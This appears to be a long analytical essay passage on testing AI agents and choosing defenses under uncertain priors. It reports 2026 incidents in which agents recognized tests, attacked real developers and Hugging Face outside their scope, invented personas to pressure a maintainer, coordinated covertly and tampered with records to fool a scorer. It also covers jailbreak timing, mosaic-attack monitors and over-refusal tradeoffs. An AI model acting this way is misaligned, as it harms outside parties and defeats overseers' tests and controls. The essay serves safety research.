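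Retraining a model each time it fails a test makes its later passes harder to interpret. The failures may stop because the bad aim is gone or because the model has become better at recognizing tests, and the developer sees the same string of passes either way.

The shared draw does have an advantage, because a test of one copy is a test of them all. If a bad system fails 1 percent of tests, 459 tests have a 99 percent chance of exposing it, whether the developer runs ten copies or a million. With 1,000 independent draws, the same assurance about each deployment would take 459,000 tests. A developer can also restart a model from a saved point, change one detail and see whether it acts differently, which nobody can do with a human attacker. Anthropic did this when it investigated its incidents. Once the developer finds a fault, it can withdraw or retrain every copy it hosts.

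### Can models tell a test from real use?

In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

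But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests. We therefore can't infer the failure rate in use from the 0.4 percent rate in tests.

A test environment can contain more clues than its designers realize. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported on running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The exercise measured what an agent can find out, but not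 whether it then behaves differently.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. If a model concludes that its targets are simulated, it may attack them more freely than real ones, and the test then overstates the danger. Anthropic encountered this problem when it recreated the conditions of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In the reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

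A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence of what drives its behavior. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although it had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later showed the same evidence to other instances of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, and those instances were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The result most relevant to testing is that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

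### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate each one. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Three researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

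The agents apparently wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the calculated flags would have passed. An agent that knew exactly how the scorer worked would not have had this reason to attack Hugging Face. Similarly, in the earlier game with one sensitive target, an attacker who knew less about the defense did more damage.

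The incident also resembles the case of a shared draw. Most of the tens of thousands of agents had nothing to do with the attack, but of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90 percent quickly joined, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Shared weights explain only part of this, because the agents could persuade each other and ran several models, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. Some agents accepted experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, which a game with a separate payoff for each copy would not predict.

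The UK institute had an incident of its own the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
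|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent reasoned, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

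Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, but the nine were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The exercise also encouraged agents to go out of bounds. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

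Later experiments tested how much of this was chance. Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). From that point on, the attack depended much more on which model was running than on chance, so a second copy of Mythos 5 in the same position would probably have done the same. AISI ran its own replays and edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The attack rate did not fall (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026), and the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

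AISI also built a simulation to see whether other models would do something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes took that as approval. AISI names the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation.

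OpenAI's own testing ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both results may be correct for the situations each organization tested. But a developer who had seen only OpenAI's result for Astra would have had no reason to expect 29.2 percent in a different test.

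The harm such a system could do is also growing. In December 2026, AISI published results for a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target domain in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the exercise was easier than a real attack. For example, no human or AI team was responding to intrusions, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models attacked because AISI had told them to, so the result helps estimate the loss given a bad type but not the probability of that type.

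### A task or a hidden aim

In all the unrequested attacks, the agents were trying to finish an assigned exercise or get credit for it. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task and no attempts to coordinate or evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did coordinate, and at least a fifth of those whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied were interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

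Whether the bad type is rare therefore depends on what counts as an aim that the operator would reject. If finishing the task by forbidden means counts, the type is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations at least some of the time. If the model must keep the aim from task to task and conceal it, none of the 2026 incidents is a clear example. An agent that wants a high score by any means has no particular reason to behave well in a test and may well cheat, which is how AISI noticed, whereas a system with a hidden aim has good reason to behave well until the tests are over.

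It would be a mistake to use any of the percentages as a prior. AISI's 29.2 percent is the rate at which one model attacked in one simulated setting. More runs would make that figure more precise, but they would still test only one system, and the prior is over the kinds of system a developer might end up with. Anthropic's search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no incident of similar severity beyond the four. That rate is tiny, but most of the transcripts probably gave the model little chance to attack anyone outside, because the search was deliberately broad and only 9.2 million of them showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look.

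### Improbable, or impossible to estimate?

It is reasonable to think a stable hidden aim is improbable, because the assigned tasks already explain what the agents did. Developers also choose how they train their models and can look for such aims before release. Anthropic considers the behavior in its incidents a more severe form of failings it already knew about, and thinks it unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its newer models did better in the reconstructions, and more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

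Encouraging test results are good evidence against a system that hides its aims badly, but much weaker evidence against one that recognizes tests, because such a system would produce the same results. Interpretability research could help because it examines a model's internal activity rather than relying on its behavior. So far, Anthropic has described the interpretability findings from the Mythos 5 incident as weak evidence that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

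Others hold that nobody can quantify the probability yet. AISI says it saw a small number of events in its July incident, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. After the September simulation, it added that a full assessment would have to detect kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, and it calls how to do this an urgent and open technical question. Anthropic agrees that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are representative of a model's behavior in deployment. These statements are about how often models visibly misbehave, and the probability that a model has a concealed aim must be even harder to estimate.

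The companies hold some of the missing evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the model's behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, search the training data for similar behavior, and see what happens when developers leave out parts of that data. This access would help explain the misbehavior people have noticed and might show whether training rewards concealment.

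The two positions are compatible, since a probability can be low without anyone knowing whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. But if a defender averages over types, the result depends mostly on that difference, and a low average would be almost no evidence about the loss from a type this rare. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a bad system at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. If a bad system would fail 1 percent of tests, 1,000 passes bring both estimates below 1 in 200,000, and the disagreement hardly matters. If it would recognize every test and pass it, 1,000 passes leave the experts as far apart as before.

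## Guarantees that do not rest on the prior, and what they cost

If two experts disagree about a probability by a factor of a thousand and no test can settle it, a defender may want to choose a defense without using that probability. Decision theory offers rules for doing this, and other rules that use the prior without trusting it completely. Both kinds usually protect better against a strong attacker, but they lead to greater losses to common attackers or worse service for honest users.

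### The two routes under other rules

In the two-route example, the defender puts a share $c$ of its protection on route A and the rest on route B. The weak type causes a loss of $1-c$, and the strong type causes a loss of $10c$ as long as $c$ is at least one half. With a prior of 0.05 on the strong type, the defender minimizes the average loss by putting all its protection on route A.

A defender can ignore the prior and minimize the loss against the worst type:

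$$\min_x \max_t L_t(x).$$

The strong type always does more damage here, so the defender minimizes $10c$ by splitting its protection evenly. The worst loss is then 5.

This rule breaks down if some type is unstoppable. Suppose a third type would cause a loss of 20 whatever the defender did. The worst loss is then 20 under every split, so the defender has no reason to prefer one split to another. It can avoid this by minimizing its largest regret, where the regret against a type is the loss minus the lowest loss the defender could have achieved against that type:

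$$R_t(x) = L_t(x) - \min_{x'} L_t(x').$$

The regret against the unstoppable type is zero, so that type no longer affects the choice of $c$. Against the weak type, the best possible loss is 0, so the regret is $1-c$. Against the strong type, the best possible loss is 5, so the regret is $10c-5$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $c = 6/11$, where both are $5/11$.

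A defender may also trust its prior mostly but not entirely. If it thinks a share $\varepsilon$ of the prior could be wrong in any way at all, it can minimize

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_t p(t)\,L_t(x) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_t L_t(x).$$

Because the strong type always causes the worst loss here, this has the same effect as raising that type's prior from 0.05 to $0.05 + 0.95\varepsilon$. The optimum jumps from route A to the even split when the raised prior reaches 1/11, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.3 percent.

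The last rule minimizes the average loss over the worst 5 percent of cases, the conditional value at risk from earlier. The strong type makes up exactly 5 percent of attackers, so this average is 10 with everything on route A and 5 with an even split. The even split gives a lower average for any tail smaller than 55 percent of attackers.

| What the defender minimizes | Share on route A | Loss to weak type | Loss to strong type | Average loss | Uses the prior |
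|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Worst type's loss | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.725 | No |
| Largest regret | 6/11 | 0.45 | 5.45 | 0.705 | No |
| Average loss, if 5% of the prior may be wrong | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.725 | Yes |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.725 | Yes |

The last two rules give the same plan as the worst-case rule here, but only because the prior on the strong type is fairly high. If the defender lowers it to 0.001, the worst 5 percent of attackers are 2 percent strong and 98 percent weak. The average loss in this tail is 0.2 with everything on route A and 0.59 with an even split, so the defender goes back to protecting only route A. A defender that allows for a 5 percent error in the prior makes the same choice, but one that allows for an error of more than about 9 percent chooses the even split even when its prior on the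 strong type is zero.

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies the regret rule to a defender who chooses at random among cryptographic algorithms without knowing the attacker's budget. For plans tuned to a single budget, the largest regret in breach probability was between 0.062 and 0.232. The plan that minimized the largest regret in the defender's utility reduced this to 0.050 by spreading its choices over four algorithms. Its utility regret was the same at two budgets, much as the two regrets are equal at $c = 6/11$. The defender needed to know which budgets were possible, but not how likely each one was.

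### Ranges instead of probabilities

The same idea works when the defender doesn't know the attacker's exact payoffs. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes ARROW, an algorithm designed for games about protecting wildlife and other natural resources. ARROW minimizes the defender's largest regret when the defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs.

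*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) also starts from ranges but minimizes the worst loss instead of the largest regret. The defender knows its own payoffs exactly and assumes nothing about how likely each value in a range is. The attacker observes and responds as in the standard model.

For each target, the defender works out the minimum and maximum that the attacker could expect to gain by attacking it. The attacker can always get at least the highest of these minimums by choosing the target it belongs to. Any target whose maximum is below that amount is safe, because the attacker will certainly do better elsewhere. The defender then looks for the guard schedule that minimizes its worst loss over the remaining targets.

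In Gan and colleagues' game, one guard protects two targets, and the attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. Suppose the defender now loses 4 from a successful attack on B but still loses 1 from one on A. The defender still guards A 75 percent of the time, and its expected loss is 0.25 if it is right about the attacker's gains. But if the attacker actually gains 1.1 from B, it attacks B and the defender's expected loss is 3.

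Suppose the defender knows only that A is worth between 2.5 and 3.5 to the attacker and B between 0.8 and 1.2. If the defender guards A 67 percent of the time, every attacker within those ranges does better by attacking A, and the defender loses 0.33. The defender accepts an extra loss of 0.08 to avoid a possible loss of 3, and this protection does not depend on how common the attackers who would otherwise have chosen B are. The guarantee does not cover attackers outside the ranges. For example, an attacker who gains 3 from A and 2 from B will attack B, and the defender loses 2.68.

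Kiekintveld and colleagues found a similarly small loss in 200 random games. As they widened the ranges, the defender did slightly worse against an attacker whose payoffs matched the original estimates, but gained a guarantee against all the others. The method also solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact solver needed for 300.

Kiekintveld and colleagues then compared the interval method with Bayesian methods in games where the attacker's payoffs followed known distributions. They turned each distribution into a range around its mean and scored every plan by its average over 100,000 simulated attackers. The interval method did better than the best Bayesian approximation with uniform distributions and slightly worse with normal ones, mostly when the payoffs were very uncertain. This is a good result for a method that ignores most of the information in the distributions,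 though it was helped by the researchers trying eight range widths in each setting and keeping the best.

The width of the ranges also affects the guarantee. The tested widths ran from 0.6 to 2 standard deviations on each side of the mean. For a normal distribution, the narrowest range leaves out more than half of the possible payoffs, and the widest still leaves out about 5 percent. The best widths, measured in standard deviations, were generally smaller in games with more uncertainty. A defender who chooses the ranges to get a good average may therefore exclude the unusual attackers that a worst-case method is supposed to cover.

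### Several kinds of error at once

A defender can be wrong about more than the attacker's payoffs. In *Stop the Compartmentalization*, Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) handle several kinds of error in one method. The defender sets limits on how far off its estimates of the attacker's payoffs may be, how far the guards may stray from their planned schedule, and how badly the attacker may misjudge that schedule. To allow for an attacker who is not fully rational, the defender assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to attack a target it values more as one it values less.

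The defender then chooses the schedule with the best result under the worst combination of errors within those limits. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to a Bayesian approach because defenders in areas such as counterterrorism may not have enough data to construct a prior. They also avoid assuming that the attacker might do anything, because that can lead to "extremely conservative strategies".

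Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that allowing for one kind of error offers limited protection against another. In games with six targets and small errors of every kind, their method guaranteed the defender an average payoff of 0.19, where individual payoffs ran from −10 to 10. The interval method guaranteed −0.06, a method for errors in execution and observation −0.26, and a method for imperfect rationality −0.97. They had even tuned the interval method and the method for execution and observation errors to do as well as possible.

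These scores measure worst-case performance, which the combined method is designed to improve. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the method with Bayesian solutions, so their results don't show how much average performance a defender would give up by using it. The full method took 85 seconds to solve a game with nine targets, although faster versions for particular combinations of errors handled much larger games.

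### Safety against every malicious user

La Malfa and colleagues apply their requirement, that a defense be safe against every malicious type, to mosaic attacks on language models, in which someone splits a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. The defense must never let a malicious user complete a harmful request over a conversation with a fixed number of turns, however cleverly they ask.

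A defense that meets this standard has zero failures on average under any prior. Conversely, if a defense has zero failures on average under a prior that gives every malicious type some probability, it meets the standard. This is the only case in which a low average is enough to show that, because the bound $\eta/p(t)$ is zero for every type when $\eta$ is zero.

A developer can meet the standard with a model that refuses every request. La Malfa and colleagues assume that a conversation consisting only of refusals never produces the harmful result, so such a model gets the best possible safety score. They prove that always refusing is an equilibrium of the game between the malicious user and the defender. A developer who trained a model only to win that game could therefore end up with a useless one.

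Their solution is to make safety a condition and helpfulness the goal. Among all defenses with zero failures, the developer picks the one that is most helpful to the benign user it serves worst:

$$\max_{x \in X_0} \; \min_{b} \; H_b(x).$$

Here $X_0$ is the set of defenses that never fail against any malicious type, and $H_b(x)$ is the expected helpfulness to benign type $b$. The formula contains no prior over malicious or benign users.

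How helpful a defense can be while keeping such a guarantee depends on what information it retains from earlier questions. Suppose a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar both ask how to open a certain lock, but the burglar has earlier asked when a particular house's owner will be away. A defense that uses only the latest question must answer both people with the same probability $q$. If an answer completes the burglar's plan, the defense fails against the burglar with probability at least $q$. Zero failures therefore requires $q = 0$, so the apprentice never gets an answer.

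Checking only a fixed number of earlier questions doesn't solve the problem in general, because the burglar can ask the revealing question first and then ask innocent ones until it is out of view. La Malfa and colleagues prove that for any window shorter than the conversation, in some cases a defense can't be both perfectly safe and at all useful.

The proposed "watchman" is a running record of whatever earlier information affects whether the next question is safe to answer. With an exact watchman, a defense can have zero failures and still help honest users, provided that the useful answers are safe and that the same answer is good enough for users whose situations the defense cannot distinguish.

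An exact monitor for an attack with $m$ pieces can need $2^m$ states, one for each combination of pieces that has already appeared. With 30 pieces, that is more than a billion states, but a computer can store the current state in 30 bits, one for each piece.

Recognizing a harmful combination may take much more work. Suppose the watchman has stored $N$ items and can learn whether a combination is harmful only by asking a separate judge. If harmful combinations follow no pattern, a method that never makes a mistake may have to check all $2^N$ combinations. A randomized method that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time still needs about a third as many checks on average in the worst case. But harmful combinations usually do follow a pattern. If adding information to a harmful collection never makes it harmless, one check of all the stored items together shows whether they contain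 a harmful combination.

In practice, any watchman a developer used would make mistakes. If it misses any given dangerous moment with probability at most $\delta$, a conversation of $N$ turns fails with probability at most $N\delta$. A miss rate of 0.1 percent therefore limits the probability of failure over 100 turns to 10 percent. This must be the miss rate on the hardest case, since the attacker chooses the case. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a monitor that approves everything. If one in a thousand of the developer's test conversations is unsafe, this monitor is 99.9 percent accurate, but an attacker who uses one of the unsafe conversations succeeds every time.

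Their result on learning gives a lower bound on how much a cautious monitor must refuse. Suppose there are 100 possible pieces, some unknown set of three is harmful, and the developer can examine conversations with at most ten pieces each. Their bound implies that after 100 such conversations, a monitor that is 95 percent certain to catch the harmful set must, on average, refuse at least 80 percent of all sets of three. But if the developer could examine conversations with nearly all the pieces in them, 100 well-chosen conversations would identify the harmful set exactly.

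The model covers a team of attackers who share the pieces, but only if the defense records all their questions in a single history. A developer that keeps a separate history for each account has much the same problem as a defense with a short memory, because the revealing question may have come from another account.

### Guarantees stated as a price

A developer can also avoid the prior by stating how much an attack costs. Such a guarantee has the form

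$$L(x,a) \leq \delta \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ that costs at most } B.$$

If loss is the attacker's probability of success, this means that no attacker who spends $B$ or less succeeds with probability above $\delta$. Cryptographers make claims like this. An attacker who guesses $2^{80}$ keys, more than a trillion trillion, has a chance of about one in 280 trillion of finding a random 128-bit key. That chance is the same whether spy agencies make up a tenth of all attackers or a billionth. It applies only to guessing. Claims that cover cleverer methods usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which researchers believe but haven't proved.

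Language models have no comparable theory, so evaluators attack them to estimate how much effort a successful attack takes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak that made each model comply with most of a set of requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

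AISI expects a novice would have taken far longer. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate the risk, because the measure ignores whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the result a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere.

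In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, Davies of the AISI team reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls the measure "pretty rough" and adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

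The 40-fold difference is good evidence that developers can make attacks take longer, but it is not a cryptographic guarantee. That would require a lower limit on the time the fastest attack takes. An expert's success in 7 hours shows only that the fastest attack takes someone with those skills no more than 7 hours, and another team might find a quicker one the next day. The 7-hour figure also depends partly on luck. If it was the length of a single search, and search times vary as much as the waiting time for a random event, the average search could take anywhere from 2 hours to 11 days.

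A reliable lower limit would be useful only if it exceeded the budget of the strongest attacker the developer worries about. At an invented rate of 200 dollars an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs 1,400 dollars. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, even the novice has up to 30,000 dollars, enough for 150 hours if an expert were willing to do the work. Because a universal jailbreak can be shared, the relevant budget is what all its users could spend together. A hundred buyers could split the 1,400 dollars at 14 dollars each.

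To set $B$, the developer still has to judge who might attack, but it needs only an upper limit on their resources rather than a full prior. An estimate of the resources a successful attack requires is also useful to people who disagree about the prior, since each can compare it with the attackers they have in mind. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues already contains such an estimate, the time its testers need to evade the safeguards. The developer needs a prior over novices' patience only to convert that time into expected harm.

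### What the defender gives up

Some of the drawbacks of better protection affect honest users, as experiments by La Malfa and colleagues show. They trained open models to resist mosaic attacks by having them play against a trained attacker, then tested them against an untrained attacker. The table shows the results on held-out mosaic requests and on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests.

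| Model and test | Attack success before and after training | Harmless requests refused before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mosaic requests | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma, mosaic requests | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |

Qwen became much safer on the mosaic requests, with almost no effect on honest users. On WildJailbreak, Gemma refused about one more harmless request in ten, while attack success fell by only six percentage points. None of these defenses is close to zero failures, so the figures don't show what share of harmless requests a model would have to refuse to meet the worst-case standard. That share depends on how well the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the Gemma result suggests it could be large.

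The defender also reduces protection against common attacks. Suppose 1,000 attackers come to the two routes and only one of them is strong. With all protection on route A, the total loss is 10, all of it from the strong attacker. With an even split, the strong attacker causes a loss of 5 and the 999 weak ones cause 499.5, for a total of 504.5. The split adds about a hundred times as much harm as it prevents. Minimizing the largest regret is only slightly better, with a total loss of about 460. If the prior is roughly right, both choices are much worse than protecting only route A, so a defender who can estimate the prior even roughly shouldn't ignore it.

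A defender can compromise by limiting the loss against each type and using the prior to choose among the defenses that meet those limits. With the original prior of 0.05, a defender who will accept a loss of at most 7 against the strong type puts 70 percent of its protection on route A. The average loss is then 0.635, between the 0.5 of the Bayesian plan and the 0.725 of the even split. If the prior is wrong, the average changes but the limit of 7 still holds. La Malfa and colleagues' formula has the same structure, with a limit of zero failures and helpfulness in place of the average loss. The defender must choose a limit that some defense can meet. In the two-route example, no split gets the loss against the strong type below 5.

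### Types missing from the list

A worst-case rule covers only the types the defender thought of. Suppose the strong type knows about a third route, C, and the defender doesn't. The defender splits its protection evenly between A and B and believes it can lose at most 5. The strong type attacks C, which has no protection, and causes a loss of 10. If the defender had known about C, it could have put a third of its protection on each route and limited the loss to 6.7. The regret rule, the uncertain prior and the tail average all fail in the same way.

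Adding a type can change the plan just as drastically. Suppose someone suggests an attacker who uses only route B and does 100 units of harm if unopposed. To minimize the worst loss, the defender must now put 91 percent of its protection on route B, whether such an attacker is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The weak type's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the original strong type's from 5 to 9.1. The defender no longer has to say how likely each type is, but it must decide which types are too unlikely to include, and that decision can matter as much as the prior did.

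A guarantee about how much effort a successful attack takes avoids this problem in principle, because it covers every attack below a certain level of effort, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But a developer who estimates that level by hiring testers learns only about the attacks the testers tried. If the testers spend a month on elaborate disguises and never try a simple one that works in 10 minutes, the developer will estimate that a successful attack takes a month.
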